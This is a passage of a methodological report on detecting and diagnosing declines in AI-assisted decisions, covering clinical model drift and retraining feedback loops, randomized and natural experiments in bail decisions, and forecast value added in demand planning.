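Twelve simulated scenarios tested all six combinations and a naive chart of the observed PPV and NPV. In each scenario, the model's accuracy dropped suddenly after 500 patients, and monitoring ran for up to 4,000. The scenarios varied the size of the drop (10 or 20 percentage points of risk), the patients it affected, and whether it affected outcomes with follow-up or without it. Clinicians in the ordinary-records version followed the model's recommendations closely.

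The naive chart was fastest when the drop affected the whole population, but among the slowest in some other scenarios. Part of its speed was misleading, because the observed PPV had already fallen when clinicians began using the model, before the model's accuracy changed.

Among the methods that corrected for treatment, overconfidence was consistently the most powerful criterion, generally by a wider margin when the decline was small or affected fewer patients. The ranking of the other two criteria depended on how widespread the decline was and whether it matched a subgroup that the researchers had chosen in advance.

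Random assignment sped up detection when the decline affected patients with follow-up, but slowed it when the decline affected patients without follow-up. Clinicians had left most patients without follow-up, so random assignment reduced the number of such cases. For the overconfidence criterion, ordinary records and randomized data gave similar results. Feng and colleagues conclude that checking ordinary records for overconfidence is a reasonable strategy in this example, although the hospital may first have to recalibrate the model.

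The simulation may favour that strategy, because its artificial decline moved patients' true risks towards 50%. This made confident predictions overconfident, which is the fault that the criterion detects. However, the alarm limits for the first two criteria made them more sensitive than usual, and the overconfidence criterion still did better. A more important limitation is that the simulated clinicians had no unrecorded reasons for their choices. A real doctor may arrange follow-up because a patient lives alone, and if ordinary records omit that reason, they would give a biased result.

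### Testing whether predictions change the data

These methods assume analysts already know that predictions affect outcomes. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, point out that ordinary drift detectors cannot distinguish changes caused by a model from changes that would have happened anyway. Their test replaces some of the model's predictions so that cases of one kind receive one label for a fixed period and the opposite label in the next. If such cases become more common whenever they receive a particular label, the predictions are probably responsible.

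In simulations, the test worked better when each label stayed the same for longer, and it became less sensitive as more cases went to the real model. It raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs. A film recommendation service could use such a test, but a hospital could not reasonably give patients arbitrary sepsis warnings. The test is also designed to detect changes in which cases arrive, so it would not detect a treatment that changes what happens to the same patients.

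*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) applies intervention tests to predictions that change the outcomes they predict. In its simulations, the rule for acting on a model's predictions had a large effect on the model's measured accuracy. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without a record of the rule people were following at the time.

### How retraining can damage a sound model

A hospital that mistakes successful treatment for drift will probably retrain the tool on recent outcomes. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) compares such retraining to judging the need for flu vaccination from a year in which most people were vaccinated. Flu risk looks low because of the vaccine, so someone reassessing the risk might conclude that nobody needs the vaccine.

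Suppose doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk of complications is 30% or more. The original model correctly predicts 40% for one group of patients, doctors treat them all, and the recorded risk falls to 20%. A model retrained only on these records predicts 20%, so doctors stop treating the group and its risk returns to 40%. The next retraining restores the original prediction, and the cycle repeats. In every second period, this group has twice as many complications as it would with treatment.

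Retraining can also reverse the ranking of patients. Suppose a second group has an untreated risk of 25%, so doctors never treat it. After the first retraining, the model ranks the 40% group below the 25% group, because its records show the first group's risk with treatment and the second group's risk without it.

The predictions may instead settle if doctors' treatment rates rise more gradually with predicted risk. For example, if the share of patients they treat is twice the predicted risk, repeated retraining brings the prediction for the group whose untreated risk is 40% to about 29%. At that level, doctors treat 57% of the group, and 29% of its members have the complication. The prediction now matches the records, so an ordinary calibration check would show no error. But a doctor who reads it as the risk without treatment will underestimate that risk by 11 percentage points.

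Liley and colleagues prove that repeated retraining can lead to either a lasting oscillation or a model that predicts its own effect. They also show that a better method of fitting the model can produce worse measured performance once people act on its predictions, so a hospital might reject a real improvement.

*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) estimated the size of this effect using data from 130,000 patients in two hospital systems. In one simulation, a model predicted deaths after admission to intensive care. The researchers assumed that 5% of its correct warnings prevented a death, changed those patients' recorded outcomes to survival, and retrained the model.

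| | No effect on outcomes | After one retraining on altered outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Specificity | 0.44 | 0.27 |

Specificity is the share of survivors the model correctly leaves unflagged. With the threshold set to catch 90% of deaths, false alarms rose from about 560 to 730 per 1,000 survivors. In the later journal version, retraining the model once reduced its specificity by 9% to 39%, according to ACP Internist.

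This loss is surprisingly large given how few patients' outcomes changed. Average specificity over all the retrainings fell from 0.60 to 0.48 when 5% of correct warnings prevented a death, and only to 0.41 when 50% did, so changed outcomes may not explain the whole loss. Sensitivity and specificity also fluctuated widely between retraining periods, and the simulation included some patients who came to harm because a low score led staff to neglect them.

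Using one model can also make another perform worse. In a second simulation, hospitals used a model that predicted acute kidney injury, and preventing these injuries also prevented some deaths. A new mortality model trained on the resulting records had a specificity of 0.58 instead of 0.63, although only 18 of 1,074 deaths had changed to survivals. An investigator who examined only the mortality model might miss the cause, because a different tool had altered the outcomes.

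A third simulation ran two models at once. Acting on one model's prediction could change the patient's condition enough to make the other model's prediction out of date. ACP Internist reports that each model reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

### When retraining still helps

The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* reports the research team's warning that a carelessly deployed model can "eventually render itself useless". Their results are less bleak, since performance in the first simulation fell after one or two retrainings and then roughly levelled off.

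*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) gives some reason for optimism by proving that, under certain conditions, repeated retraining recovers the factors that affect outcomes independently of the model, even when the model's own influence is stronger. The proof covers cases in which outcomes respond linearly to predictions, which resembles the doctors who respond gradually but not those who treat everyone above a threshold. Recovering the right factors also doesn't guarantee accurate risk estimates. For the doctors who respond gradually, the model still ranks the 40% group above the 25% group, but its predictions for both are too low.

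The choice of training data also matters. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of ways to detect and correct declining medical models, describes feedback-loop research in which retraining on the full history was more robust than updating with recent data alone. In the worked example, training on equal numbers of patients from before and after treatment began would raise the predicted risk from 20% to 30%, still below the true untreated risk of 40%.

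The same review describes a simulation of sepsis prediction during COVID-19 in which retrained models did better than unchanged ones. The patients and their disease had changed, so old data were a poor guide. Liley and colleagues think it is hard to tell from earlier data whether such changes or the effects of treatment have made a model inaccurate. They say that distinguishing the two will generally require measuring patients more often, including after treatment.

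Vaid and colleagues tried two simple repairs. One added a marker for patients whose care had changed because of a prediction, and the other left those patients out of the training data. Neither fully restored performance, and in the kidney example they made no noticeable difference when interventions were common. Leaving out these patients also removes many of those at highest risk, whose data are most needed for training.

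Liley and colleagues suggest modelling the treatment explicitly, or keeping a group of patients for whom nobody calculates the score. Another option is to keep using the old score and add the new one to it, so that doctors act on the first score and then on the risk that remains. Every option except the unscored group depends on knowing what staff did in response to each prediction. If the hospital has not recorded this, it cannot later tell which survivors were false alarms and which the tool helped to save.

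## Which experiments separate the tool from its use?

Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* that monitoring can show that decisions have got worse, but cannot establish whether the tool is responsible because it has no comparison group. Experiments provide a comparison by changing who gets advice, when they get it or which version of the tool gives it.

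### Three measurements, repeated over time

The simplest experiment uses a holdout, a randomly chosen set of cases that people decide without the tool's advice. Suppose a hospital withholds the advice in one case out of ten. Decisions in the holdout measure unaided performance, and decisions in the other cases measure joint performance. The tool also runs on the holdout cases, but the hospital records its advice without showing it to anyone. Comparing that advice with the right answers measures tool-alone performance. Since nobody acts on the advice, it cannot change the outcomes it predicts.

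In this invented example, unaided performance was 80% at launch, tool-alone performance was 88% and joint performance was 91%. Joint performance later falls to 85%, but the other two measurements differ according to the cause:

| Likely cause | Unaided | Tool alone | Joint | Rival reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse tool | 80% | 80% | 85% | New cases are harder for the tool but not for people |
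| Changed use | 80% | 88% | 85% | The tool makes as many errors as before, but they are harder to spot |
| Harder cases | 74% | 82% | 85% | The tool has got worse and people have lost skill |
| Lost skill | 74% | 88% | 85% | Less experienced staff have joined, or new cases are harder only for people |

Saved cases help test most of the rival explanations. If the tool still gets 88% of the launch cases right and users still get 80% of them right unaided, the new cases are probably harder. If the tool and the users also do worse on the launch cases, both have deteriorated. To check whether the tool's errors have become harder to spot, the hospital can show users its old errors, as described earlier. To check for staff turnover, the hospital needs only a list of who made the decisions.

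Even the right diagnosis may not explain the whole decline. Suppose that at launch, users made the right decision in 97% of cases where the tool was right and 47% of cases where it was wrong. If those rates stayed the same, a fall in tool accuracy from 88% to 80% would lower joint performance to 87%, which leaves two points unexplained. In the "lost skill" row, joint performance is lower than the tool's own 88% because users overrule good advice more often than they correct bad advice. They would do better to follow the tool every time, so they are using it badly as well as losing skill.

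The benefit (joint performance minus unaided performance) was 11 points at launch. It falls to 5 points if the tool gets worse or its use changes, but stays at 11 if cases get harder or people lose skill. This comparison is useful where an experiment can measure the benefit but not the individual rates, as in bail decisions.

### When some outcomes stay hidden

In bail cases, the court cannot observe what defendants facing cash bail would have done if released without it. This problem, known as selective labels, makes a judge's error rate impossible to calculate. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) shows that an experiment can still measure how much advice changes the error rate.

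The two main requirements of their method are that a random process decides in which cases the judge sees the advice, and that defendants don't know whether she saw it. If they knew, the advice might affect their behaviour directly, and not only through her decision.

The judge can make two kinds of error. She can release someone who is then arrested again, which the court can observe. She can also demand cash bail from a "harmless" defendant, one who would not have been arrested again if released without it. The court cannot count these errors, but random assignment makes the share of harmless defendants the same in both groups, apart from chance. Each harmless defendant is either released or given unnecessary cash bail, so:

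released harmless₁ + unnecessary bail₁ = released harmless₀ + unnecessary bail₀

Here 1 means with advice and 0 means without it. Rearranging gives:

unnecessary bail₁ − unnecessary bail₀ = released harmless₀ − released harmless₁

The court can observe everything on the right-hand side. (The published article prints this step with the sign reversed, but its theorem is correct.) In an invented example:

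| Per 1,000 cases | Without advice | With advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released and arrested again | 150 | 135 | −15 |
| Released and not arrested again | 600 | 605 | +5 |
| Unnecessary bail, if 700 defendants are harmless | 100 | 95 | −5 |
| Unnecessary bail, if 800 defendants are harmless | 200 | 195 | −5 |

The advice prevents 20 errors per 1,000 cases under either assumption about how many defendants are harmless. The judge's total errors fall from 250 to 230 if 700 defendants are harmless, and from 350 to 330 if 800 are. This calculation counts both kinds of error equally, but the court can weight them differently.

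A court could repeat the experiment every year to see whether the benefit had shrunk, but it could not compare the judge's error rates between years, because the share of harmless defendants may have changed and so would no longer cancel out.

### Estimating what the tool would do alone

The experiment has no group in which the tool decides alone, but Ben-Michael and colleagues can calculate the best and worst it could have done compared with the judge. When the tool and the judge agree, they are both right or both wrong, so those cases don't affect the comparison. When the tool recommends cash bail and the judge releases the defendant, the defendant's later behaviour shows which was right. The only uncertainty comes from cases in which the tool recommends release and the judge demands cash bail.

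The trial took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, and tested the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score based on age and criminal history. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of the same paper, give the number of cases for each combination of recommendation and decision:

| | Judge without advice | Judge with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Both favour release | 510 | 543 |
| Both favour cash bail | 149 | 173 |
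| Tool favours cash bail, judge releases | 195 | 162 |
| Tool favours release, judge demands cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Total | 943 | 948 |

If a quarter of the 195 defendants released against the tool's advice were arrested again, the same rate as in the whole sample, the tool would have been right about 49 of them and wrong about 146, giving it 97 more errors than the judge. That difference would fall to 8 if the tool was right about all 89 defendants in the last row, and rise to 186 if it was wrong about all of them. The tool's error rate would therefore be between 0.8 and 19.7 percentage points higher than the judge's.

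The range is narrower when the judge and the tool agree more often. Random assignment also narrows it, because outcomes among defendants whose judge saw the advice provide information about similar defendants whose judge did not.

The same method works for any system that can process the old cases, even one that nobody used in the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried Llama 3, an open-source language model, and found that its decisions would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge's did. A court could compare the old and new versions of its own tool this way, without using either one to decide a real case.

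### Results of the Dane County trial

The judge agreed with the tool in 69.9% of cases when she didn't see its advice and in 75.5% when she did, an increase of 5.6 percentage points with a standard error of 2.0. But the advice did not significantly change her overall error rate or the rate of either kind of error. Ben-Michael and colleagues present these interim results, from 1,891 first-arrest cases, to illustrate their method.

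The judge's bail decisions help explain how her agreement with the tool could rise without much effect on accuracy. She demanded cash bail in 25.2% of cases without the tool's advice and 25.6% with it. With the advice, she demanded bail from more of the people the tool rated risky and fewer of those it rated safe. The advice therefore changed who had to pay bail more than how many people did, and the new choices were not detectably better.

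A small gain or loss is still possible. If a quarter of released defendants were arrested again, a simple comparison of the two groups would have a 95% margin of error of about ±7 percentage points. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for defendants' characteristics, which should narrow the margin somewhat. The trial is good evidence that the judge responded to the advice, but weaker evidence that her accuracy stayed the same.

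The tool alone would have required unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. Overall, her decisions were clearly preferable if one unnecessary bail requirement counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as one release followed by an arrest. At lower weights, the comparison was inconclusive.

### When advice in one case affects the next

All these calculations assume that advice in one case does not affect the judge's decisions in others. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, question this assumption. The Dane County trial involved a single judge, who saw the score only when the case number was even. A judge who wants to be consistent might ignore a score that she sees in only half of her cases. She might also learn from the score what to look for, and apply that to the odd-numbered cases.

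In one of Raji and Liu's models, a judge follows the advice only if she has seen it in more than a certain share of her cases. If that share is 60%, a trial that provides the advice in half of all cases will show no effect, but giving it to her in every case could change many decisions. In their other models, judges become less responsive after seeing too many high-risk predictions or too many errors.

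Ben-Michael and colleagues limited their analysis to first arrests to make the assumption of no spill-over more plausible. An earlier test on the Dane County data found no evidence of spill-over, but Wang and Baiocchi (2026) note in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* that the researchers who ran it acknowledged it might have been too weak to detect any. Wang and Baiocchi also reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in users' behaviour over time.

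They calculate how large the resulting error can be. In one model, people agree with the tool more often as they get used to it, whether or not it is right. If a long trial randomises each case separately, its estimate of the benefit is wrong by:

error = −(1 − p) × (2a − 1) × β

Here p is the share of cases with advice, a is the tool's accuracy, and β is how much constant use would raise the rate of agreement with the tool. If p is 0.5, a is 0.88 and β is 0.2, the trial underestimates the benefit of constant use by 7.6 percentage points. Its users see advice in half the cases, so they develop only half the habit of agreeing with it. In this model that habit helps because the tool is usually right. If people instead tire of the tool's errors and begin to ignore it, the trial overestimates the benefit.

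### Staggered starts and stops

Wang and Baiocchi's solution is to randomise people instead of cases. In their "stepped double wedge" design, some people have the tool throughout, some never have it, some get it at different, randomly chosen dates, and others start with it and lose it at different dates. Researchers can then compare people with different amounts of exposure at any point in the trial.

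Suppose that the benefit was 11 points at the start, and that the results after a year are:

| Group | Accuracy after a year |
|---|---|
| Has never had the tool | 80% |
| Is using it for the first time | 91% |
| Has used it all year | 85% |
| Used it all year and has just lost it | 80% |

The tool still adds 11 points for first-time users, which Wang and Baiocchi call the immediate effect. Long-term users do 6 points worse than first-time users, which is the habituation effect. Together, these effects give the current benefit of 5 points. People who have just lost the tool do as well as people who never had it, so the "skilling effect" is zero and there is no sign of deskilling. Long-term users now probably use the tool's advice less well than they did at first.

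The change in benefit over time has two parts:

change in benefit = change in the immediate effect + habituation effect

If first-time users had also gained only 5 points, habituation could not explain the decline. Wang and Baiocchi assume that the tool stays fixed, so they attribute changes in the immediate effect to growing experience, different cases or changed working conditions. In practice, drift could also be responsible, and the hospital would need to measure the tool's performance on its own to check.

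The group that never has the tool also shows how much unaided accuracy changes through ordinary practice, so researchers don't mistake that change for an effect of the tool.

The main difficulty is finding enough people. A trial with 12 monthly steps needs at least 24 participants, which puts only one on each schedule. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of growing agreement, the staggered design needed at least about 175 decision-makers to estimate the overall benefit more accurately than case-by-case randomisation when the habit was strong, and about 3,700 when it was weak. The staggered design may still be worthwhile in a smaller trial, because case-by-case randomisation cannot separate the immediate, habituation and skilling effects without further assumptions.

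Colleagues may also tell one another what they think of the tool or compete for the same intensive care beds. In that case, Wang and Baiocchi suggest randomising whole sites, which requires even more participants.

### Crossing tool versions with users' experience

When a tool has changed while people were using it, a crossed design can separate the two. The hospital gives both the old and the new version to some experienced users and some new ones, and assigns the versions at random. Comparing launch with today covers only two of the four combinations: new users with the old version, and experienced users with the new one. In this invented example, those two results are always 91% and 85%, and only the other two reveal the cause:

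| Cause of the decline | New users, old version | New users, new version | Experienced users, old version | Experienced users, new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The new version is worse | 91% | 85% | 91% | 85% |
| Habits get worse with use | 91% | 91% | 85% | 85% |
| Old habits don't suit the new version | 91% | 91% | 91% | 85% |

The last row resembles the earlier example of the doctor who kept trusting an updated tool on elderly patients. Neither the new version nor the users' experience is harmful by itself, and restoring the old version or teaching users about the new one could solve the problem.

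The hospital can randomise which version of the tool people use, but not their past experience with it. New users may be younger or less skilled than experienced ones, so a difference between the two groups might have nothing to do with the tool. Randomly assigning people different start dates would reduce this problem because chance would determine who had used the tool longest.

If the old version is unsafe or the vendor has withdrawn it, the hospital can run the comparison on saved cases with stored advice from both versions. Before a future update, it can run the new version alongside the old one for a few weeks without showing users the new version's advice. This would show where the new version makes different errors, but not whether users would notice them.

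A crossed design needs many cases to detect a mismatch between old habits and a new version. If accuracy is about 88% in every group, it takes about 330 cases per group to detect a five-point difference between versions, averaged over both kinds of user. It takes about 1,330 per group, four times as many, to detect a five-point difference in how the update affects the two kinds of user.

### Natural experiments

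An organisation may already have data that resemble an experiment. Many tools recommend one action below a threshold score and another above it. People who score just below and just above the threshold should be similar, so a sudden change in decisions there is probably due to the tool.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 bail cases handled by 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the threshold where the tool's recommendation switched from release to detention. If a later study found a fall of only five points at the same threshold, judges would probably be giving the tool less weight. This comparison provides little evidence about cases far from the threshold or about whether the decisions are right. It also becomes unreliable if the vendor changes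 the way the score is calculated.

Plausibly Exogenous' *Algorithmic Help* (2023) summarizes the economist Alex Albright's research on bail decisions in Kentucky. Judges there already had risk scores, but in June 2011 they also began receiving recommendations, only for cases below a certain score. Albright found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. The results fit the idea that a recommendation lets a judge shift some of the blame for a mistake onto the tool. If so, judges' reliance on the tool may change with how much criticism they face, even if their view of its accuracy stays the same.

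Elections provide a test of whether a change in decisions comes from the tool or its use. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges running for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct changed little. An analyst who compared the weeks before and after the election could easily mistake this return to normal for a loss of confidence in the tool.

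### Comparing judges with the tool

Angelova and colleagues (2023) also used differences between judges to estimate how the tool would perform alone. The court assigned judges almost at random among defendants arrested at the same time and place, so different judges handled similar people.

Suppose one judge releases 80% of defendants with low risk scores, and 14% of those released miss court or are arrested again. Another judge releases 90%, with a misconduct rate of 15%. Extending this trend to a release rate of 100% gives an estimated misconduct rate of 16% if the court followed the tool and released all of them. The researchers repeated this calculation for many score thresholds, which let them compare each judge's misconduct rate with the tool's at the same release rate.

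Judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average. About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool, and nearly 70% made overrides no better than random. The other 10% did better than the tool, apparently by making good use of information it lacked. Joint performance could therefore fall if a few of the best judges retired, even if the tool and the remaining judges stayed the same.

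These results don't necessarily contradict those from Dane County, where the judge did better than the tool, because the studies measured different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, so they tested only how well judges and the tool ranked defendants by risk. In Dane County, the tool recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases and the judge demanded it in about 25%. Much of the tool's disadvantage there may therefore have come from a strict threshold rather than poor ranking. The studies also involved different courts, judges and tools.

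The estimates assume that the line was extended correctly and that judges cared only about misconduct, as the law in that city required. Without the nearly random assignment, the data would be consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the tool. A hospital could use the same approach if its rota assigned patients to doctors roughly at random, but it would need many doctors.

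### How large does a holdout need to be?

For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy at the usual 5% significance level, the number of cases needed in each period is approximately:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the accuracy before the fall and p₂ the accuracy after it. With the launch figures from the first example, a five-point fall requires:

| Measurement | Fall | Cases needed in each period |
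|---|---|---|
| Joint performance | 91% to 86% | 640 |
| Tool-alone performance | 88% to 83% | 780 |
| Unaided performance | 80% to 75% | 1,090 |
| Benefit, with unaided performance steady at 80% | 11 points to 6 | 1,640 with advice and 1,640 without |

If the hospital withholds advice in one case out of ten, it needs 10,900 cases in each period to collect 1,090 unaided decisions. A department with 300 cases a week would need about 36 weeks, and the tool or its users may have changed again by then.

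These numbers hold only if all decisions are independent. If some doctors' performance changes much more than others', 50 decisions by one doctor are less informative than one decision by each of 50 doctors, and the hospital will need more cases.

Selective labels increase the required sample sizes further. With Dane County's release rate and the same assumption about arrests, detecting a five-point difference in error rates would take about 3,800 cases per group, four times as many as the trial had. Detecting a five-point change in the benefit between two periods would take about 7,600 cases per group in each period. Adjusting for defendants' characteristics could reduce these numbers, but few individual courts could run such a study quickly.

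### Is it right to withhold the advice?

If the tool adds 11 percentage points to accuracy, withholding its advice in 1,090 cases will cause about 120 additional wrong decisions. If the benefit has already fallen to 5 points, the number is about 55. The seriousness of these errors matters as much as their number, since a missed case of sepsis is more dangerous than a delayed referral for knee pain.

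*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) concludes that a holdout may be acceptable in some settings but not others. The holdout must not expose patients to an unacceptable risk of harm, and it must respect their autonomy and treat them fairly. But not having a holdout can also harm patients. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) argues that if every patient must get a score, developers may be unable to keep the model accurate as conditions change, and everyone will get worse scores. Patients who received a score but no treatment are not an adequate substitute for a holdout.

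A hospital can reduce the risk by excluding the most dangerous cases from the holdout, but the results will not cover those cases. It can also ask doctors for a first judgement before showing them the advice, which keeps the advice available for every patient but has the drawbacks described earlier.

A holdout has a further weakness if its unaided decisions come from people who use the tool the rest of the time. In the "lost skill" row of the first table, unaided accuracy in the holdout is 74%, so the tool still seems to add 11 points. It adds only 5 points to the 80% the same people achieved before the launch. A larger holdout would only measure the weakened skill more precisely. The hospital needs a measurement from before the launch or a group that has never used the tool, and it may be too late to get either by the time anyone notices a decline.

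## What do forecasting cases show?

A forecasting office often doesn't need an experiment to measure how accurate its software would have been alone. The software produces a forecast, a person adjusts it or leaves it, and the actual figure becomes known later. An office that stores the software's forecast, the final forecast and the actual figure can score both forecasts against the same outcome. In many fields, such as weather, the forecast also has no effect on the outcome.

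Forecasting records usually don't include people's unaided performance, because people see the machine's forecast before they settle on a final one themselves. The records are therefore little help in detecting deskilling.

Sales forecasts that set stock levels are harder to judge because they affect the sales they predict. A shop that bakes 80 loaves because of a low forecast cannot sell 100, so the low forecast looks accurate. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a bakery study in which AI support made next-day sales forecasts more accurate and reduced waste, but also lowered total sales. Sales may have fallen partly because shelves emptied too early. A manager who checked only forecast errors and waste would have missed the drop in sales.

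### Forecast value added

Companies commonly measure the human contribution to a forecast as forecast value added:

forecast value added = error of the machine forecast − error of the adjusted forecast

A positive value means the adjustments helped. In this invented example, the average error of the final forecasts rises from 26% to 32% for three different reasons. The naive forecast repeats the last observed figure, so its error roughly shows how hard demand was to predict.

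| | Naive forecast | Machine forecast | Adjusted forecast | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 40% | 30% | 26% | +4 points |
| Year 2, worse model | 40% | 36% | 32% | +4 points |
| Year 2, worse adjustments | 40% | 30% | 32% | −2 points |
| Year 2, less predictable demand | 48% | 36% | 32% | +4 points |

The rise in the final error equals the rise in the machine's error minus the change in value added. These two parts always account for the full rise, unlike those in the accuracy formula for yes-or-no decisions, which leave an interaction to divide. If demand becomes less predictable, the model's error rises but stays at three-quarters of the naive forecast's error, which suggests that the model itself is as good as before.

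Value added still depends partly on the model. Suppose the model's error rises to 40% because it has no information about a new sales tax, and planners who know about the tax reduce the error to 32%. Value added doubles from 4 to 8 points because the planners had a more obvious fault to correct, although they are no more skilled than before. Running last year's model on this year's data would not show how planners would have adjusted its forecasts.

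### Adjustments at four companies

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) draws on more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies. Planners' adjustments improved accuracy on average at three of the companies. Larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy more, while smaller ones often reduced it. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones.

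An earlier version of the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), gives detailed figures for the four companies. Three were manufacturers with monthly forecasts, and the fourth was a retailer with weekly ones. The errors are average percentages of actual demand, excluding the most extreme 2%.

| | Forecasts | Naive | Machine | Adjusted | Value added |
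|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 4,013 | 39.8% | 29.1% | 39.6% | −10.5 points |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 3,392 | 41.4% | 46.9% | 26.6% | +20.3 points |
| Retailer, raised | 3,049 | 27.6% | 32.1% | 64.9% | −32.8 points |
| Retailer, lowered | 2,409 | 24.5% | 40.9% | 28.5% | +12.4 points |

*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) reports a net gain of 3.6 points for the manufacturers from upward and downward adjustments together. A ban on upward adjustments would have more than doubled that gain, to about 9 points, averaged over all the forecasts that the manufacturers' planners adjusted. The paper gives a figure of more than 20 points, but that seems to be the gain on the lowered forecasts alone.

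Whether the planners appear to improve or worsen forecasts can depend on the error measure. The manufacturers' upward adjustments increased the average error by 10.5 points but reduced the median error from 20.2% to 17.6%, so a minority of very bad forecasts must have outweighed modest improvements elsewhere in the average. Percentage errors also penalize high forecasts more than low ones, because a forecast can exceed demand by 200% but cannot fall short by more than 100%. This probably makes upward adjustments look worse than they were, but it cannot explain why 34% of them went in the wrong direction, compared with 28% of the downward ones.

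The manufacturers' larger upward adjustments were also more likely to go in the right direction, doing so 74% of the time, compared with 55% for the smaller ones. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that planners need courage to make a large change and so do it only with good reason, but make some small changes just to show they are doing their job. A consultant told them that people in review meetings adjust more of the forecasts that come up early, before they get tired. If so, a longer agenda could affect how often planners change the software's forecasts even if their opinion of the software stays the same.

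After a wrong-direction adjustment, 33% of the manufacturers' next adjustments were also in the wrong direction, about the same as the overall rate of 32%. If planners had gone in the wrong direction because they expected the effect of a promotion a month too soon, their next adjustment should have been wrong less often. Fildes and Goodwin consider misplaced optimism the most likely explanation.

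The retailer's planners were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, rather than forecasting demand. If the software predicted sales of 500 units, a planner might enter 550 to avoid running out, and the company would call that number a forecast. This difference in definitions largely explains why the upward adjustments look so inaccurate, but an analyst who knew only the error figures would have blamed the planners' judgement.

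The retailer's software was also weak, since the naive forecast had a lower average error for both upward and downward adjustments. The downward adjustments added 12.4 points of value, but the resulting forecasts were still worse than the naive ones. A high value added can therefore mean that people are spending their time correcting a poor tool's forecasts.

Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) broadly confirm the pattern in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, a reanalysis of about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners' adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were again more likely to make forecasts worse, and large downward ones were especially helpful. There was little evidence that planners made good use of relevant information the software lacked. They seemed to respond instead to irrelevant or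 less informative cues. A statistical correction for their bias improved the forecasts.

The human contribution may also depend on what people are forecasting. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* describes a large retail field experiment in which automated forecasts did best under high uncertainty and over short periods, while human involvement improved accuracy in more stable settings over longer periods. A company that moves into products with volatile demand might therefore see its planners add less value, even though neither they nor the software has changed.

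### Seven components of forecasting skill

Value added separates the person's contribution from the machine's but gives no reason for a change in either. Stewart and Lusk (1994), in *Seven components of judgmental forecasting skill*, offer a finer division. They start from the Brier skill score, which compares a forecaster's squared errors with those of someone who always predicts the average. A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one who does no better than the average scores 0. The score has three parts:

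skill = r² − (r − s_f ÷ s_o)² − [(mean forecast − mean outcome) ÷ s_o]²

Here r is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, and s_f and s_o are their standard deviations. The middle term, conditional bias, penalizes forecasts that vary too much or too little. The last term, unconditional bias, penalizes forecasts that are too high or too low on average. In a simplified form, r is the product of the other five components.

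This approach combines the skill score with the lens model, a framework from psychology in which a person judges something unseen through imperfect clues. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025), in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, explain that the components of the model's equation relate either to the task or to the judge. Applying that distinction to the seven components suggests the following division:

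| Component | What it measures | Where it mainly belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental predictability | How predictable the outcome would be with perfect information | The task itself |
| Fidelity of the information system | How well the data and guidance reflect the real situation | The information system |
| Match between environment and forecaster | Whether the forecaster gives each clue the right weight | The forecaster |
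| Reliability of information acquisition | Whether she reads the same clue the same way each time | The forecaster, but a poor display can contribute |
| Reliability of information processing | Whether she draws the same conclusion from the same clues | The forecaster |
| Conditional bias | Whether her forecasts vary too much or too little | The forecaster, unless she copies it from the guidance |
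| Unconditional bias | Whether her forecasts are too high or too low on average | The forecaster, unless she copies it from the guidance |

An AI adviser is part of the information system here, so drift in the adviser lowers fidelity. A harder case mix lowers predictability, and neither the tool nor the forecaster causes that decline. The match can fall even if the forecaster changes nothing, as it did for the doctor who kept trusting an updated tool on elderly patients.

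Suppose fidelity and processing reliability are both 0.90, the other three factors in r are 0.95 each, and there is no bias. Then r is 0.69 and skill is 0.48. If either fidelity or processing reliability alone falls to 0.80, skill drops to 0.38, so the score doesn't show whether the tool got worse or the forecaster became less consistent. Giving the forecaster some old cases twice, with the same guidance, would help to tell which. If her two sets of forecasts differ more than they did in an earlier test, she has become less consistent.

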